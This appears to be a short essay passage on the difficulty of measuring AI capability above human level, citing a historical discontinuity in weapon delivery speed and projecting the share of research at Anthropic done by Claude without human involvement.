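Tests also become less useful above the human level. Someone has to know the answers to write an ordinary exam, so a machine that gets everything right could be slightly or vastly better than the examiners. Unsolved problems can test machines beyond that level. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes and quantum gravity. But nobody knows in advance how hard an unsolved problem is, and it stops being useful as a test once somebody solves it. Finney's question from 1998, "better at what?", therefore gets harder to answer as machines improve.

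Grace's history includes a jump in how fast a weapon could be delivered across the Atlantic. The speed rose gradually with aeroplanes until 1957, when the first intercontinental missile put it about 500 years ahead of that trend. People could have predicted the jump from records of rocket speeds, though not from records of aeroplane speeds, because rockets were improving faster than planes and would cross the ocean very quickly once they could cross it at all.

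For AI, the most important trend is probably the share of research done without people, but Anthropic's figures for February and August 2026 provide only two data points. If the share of research led by Claude keeps rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 100 per cent in early 2028. If it had kept multiplying at the rate seen between February and August, it would have reached 100 per cent by November 2026, when Anthropic's engineers were still supervising Claude's code. It could also level off at 40 per cent if the remaining work needs judgement that Claude lacks.
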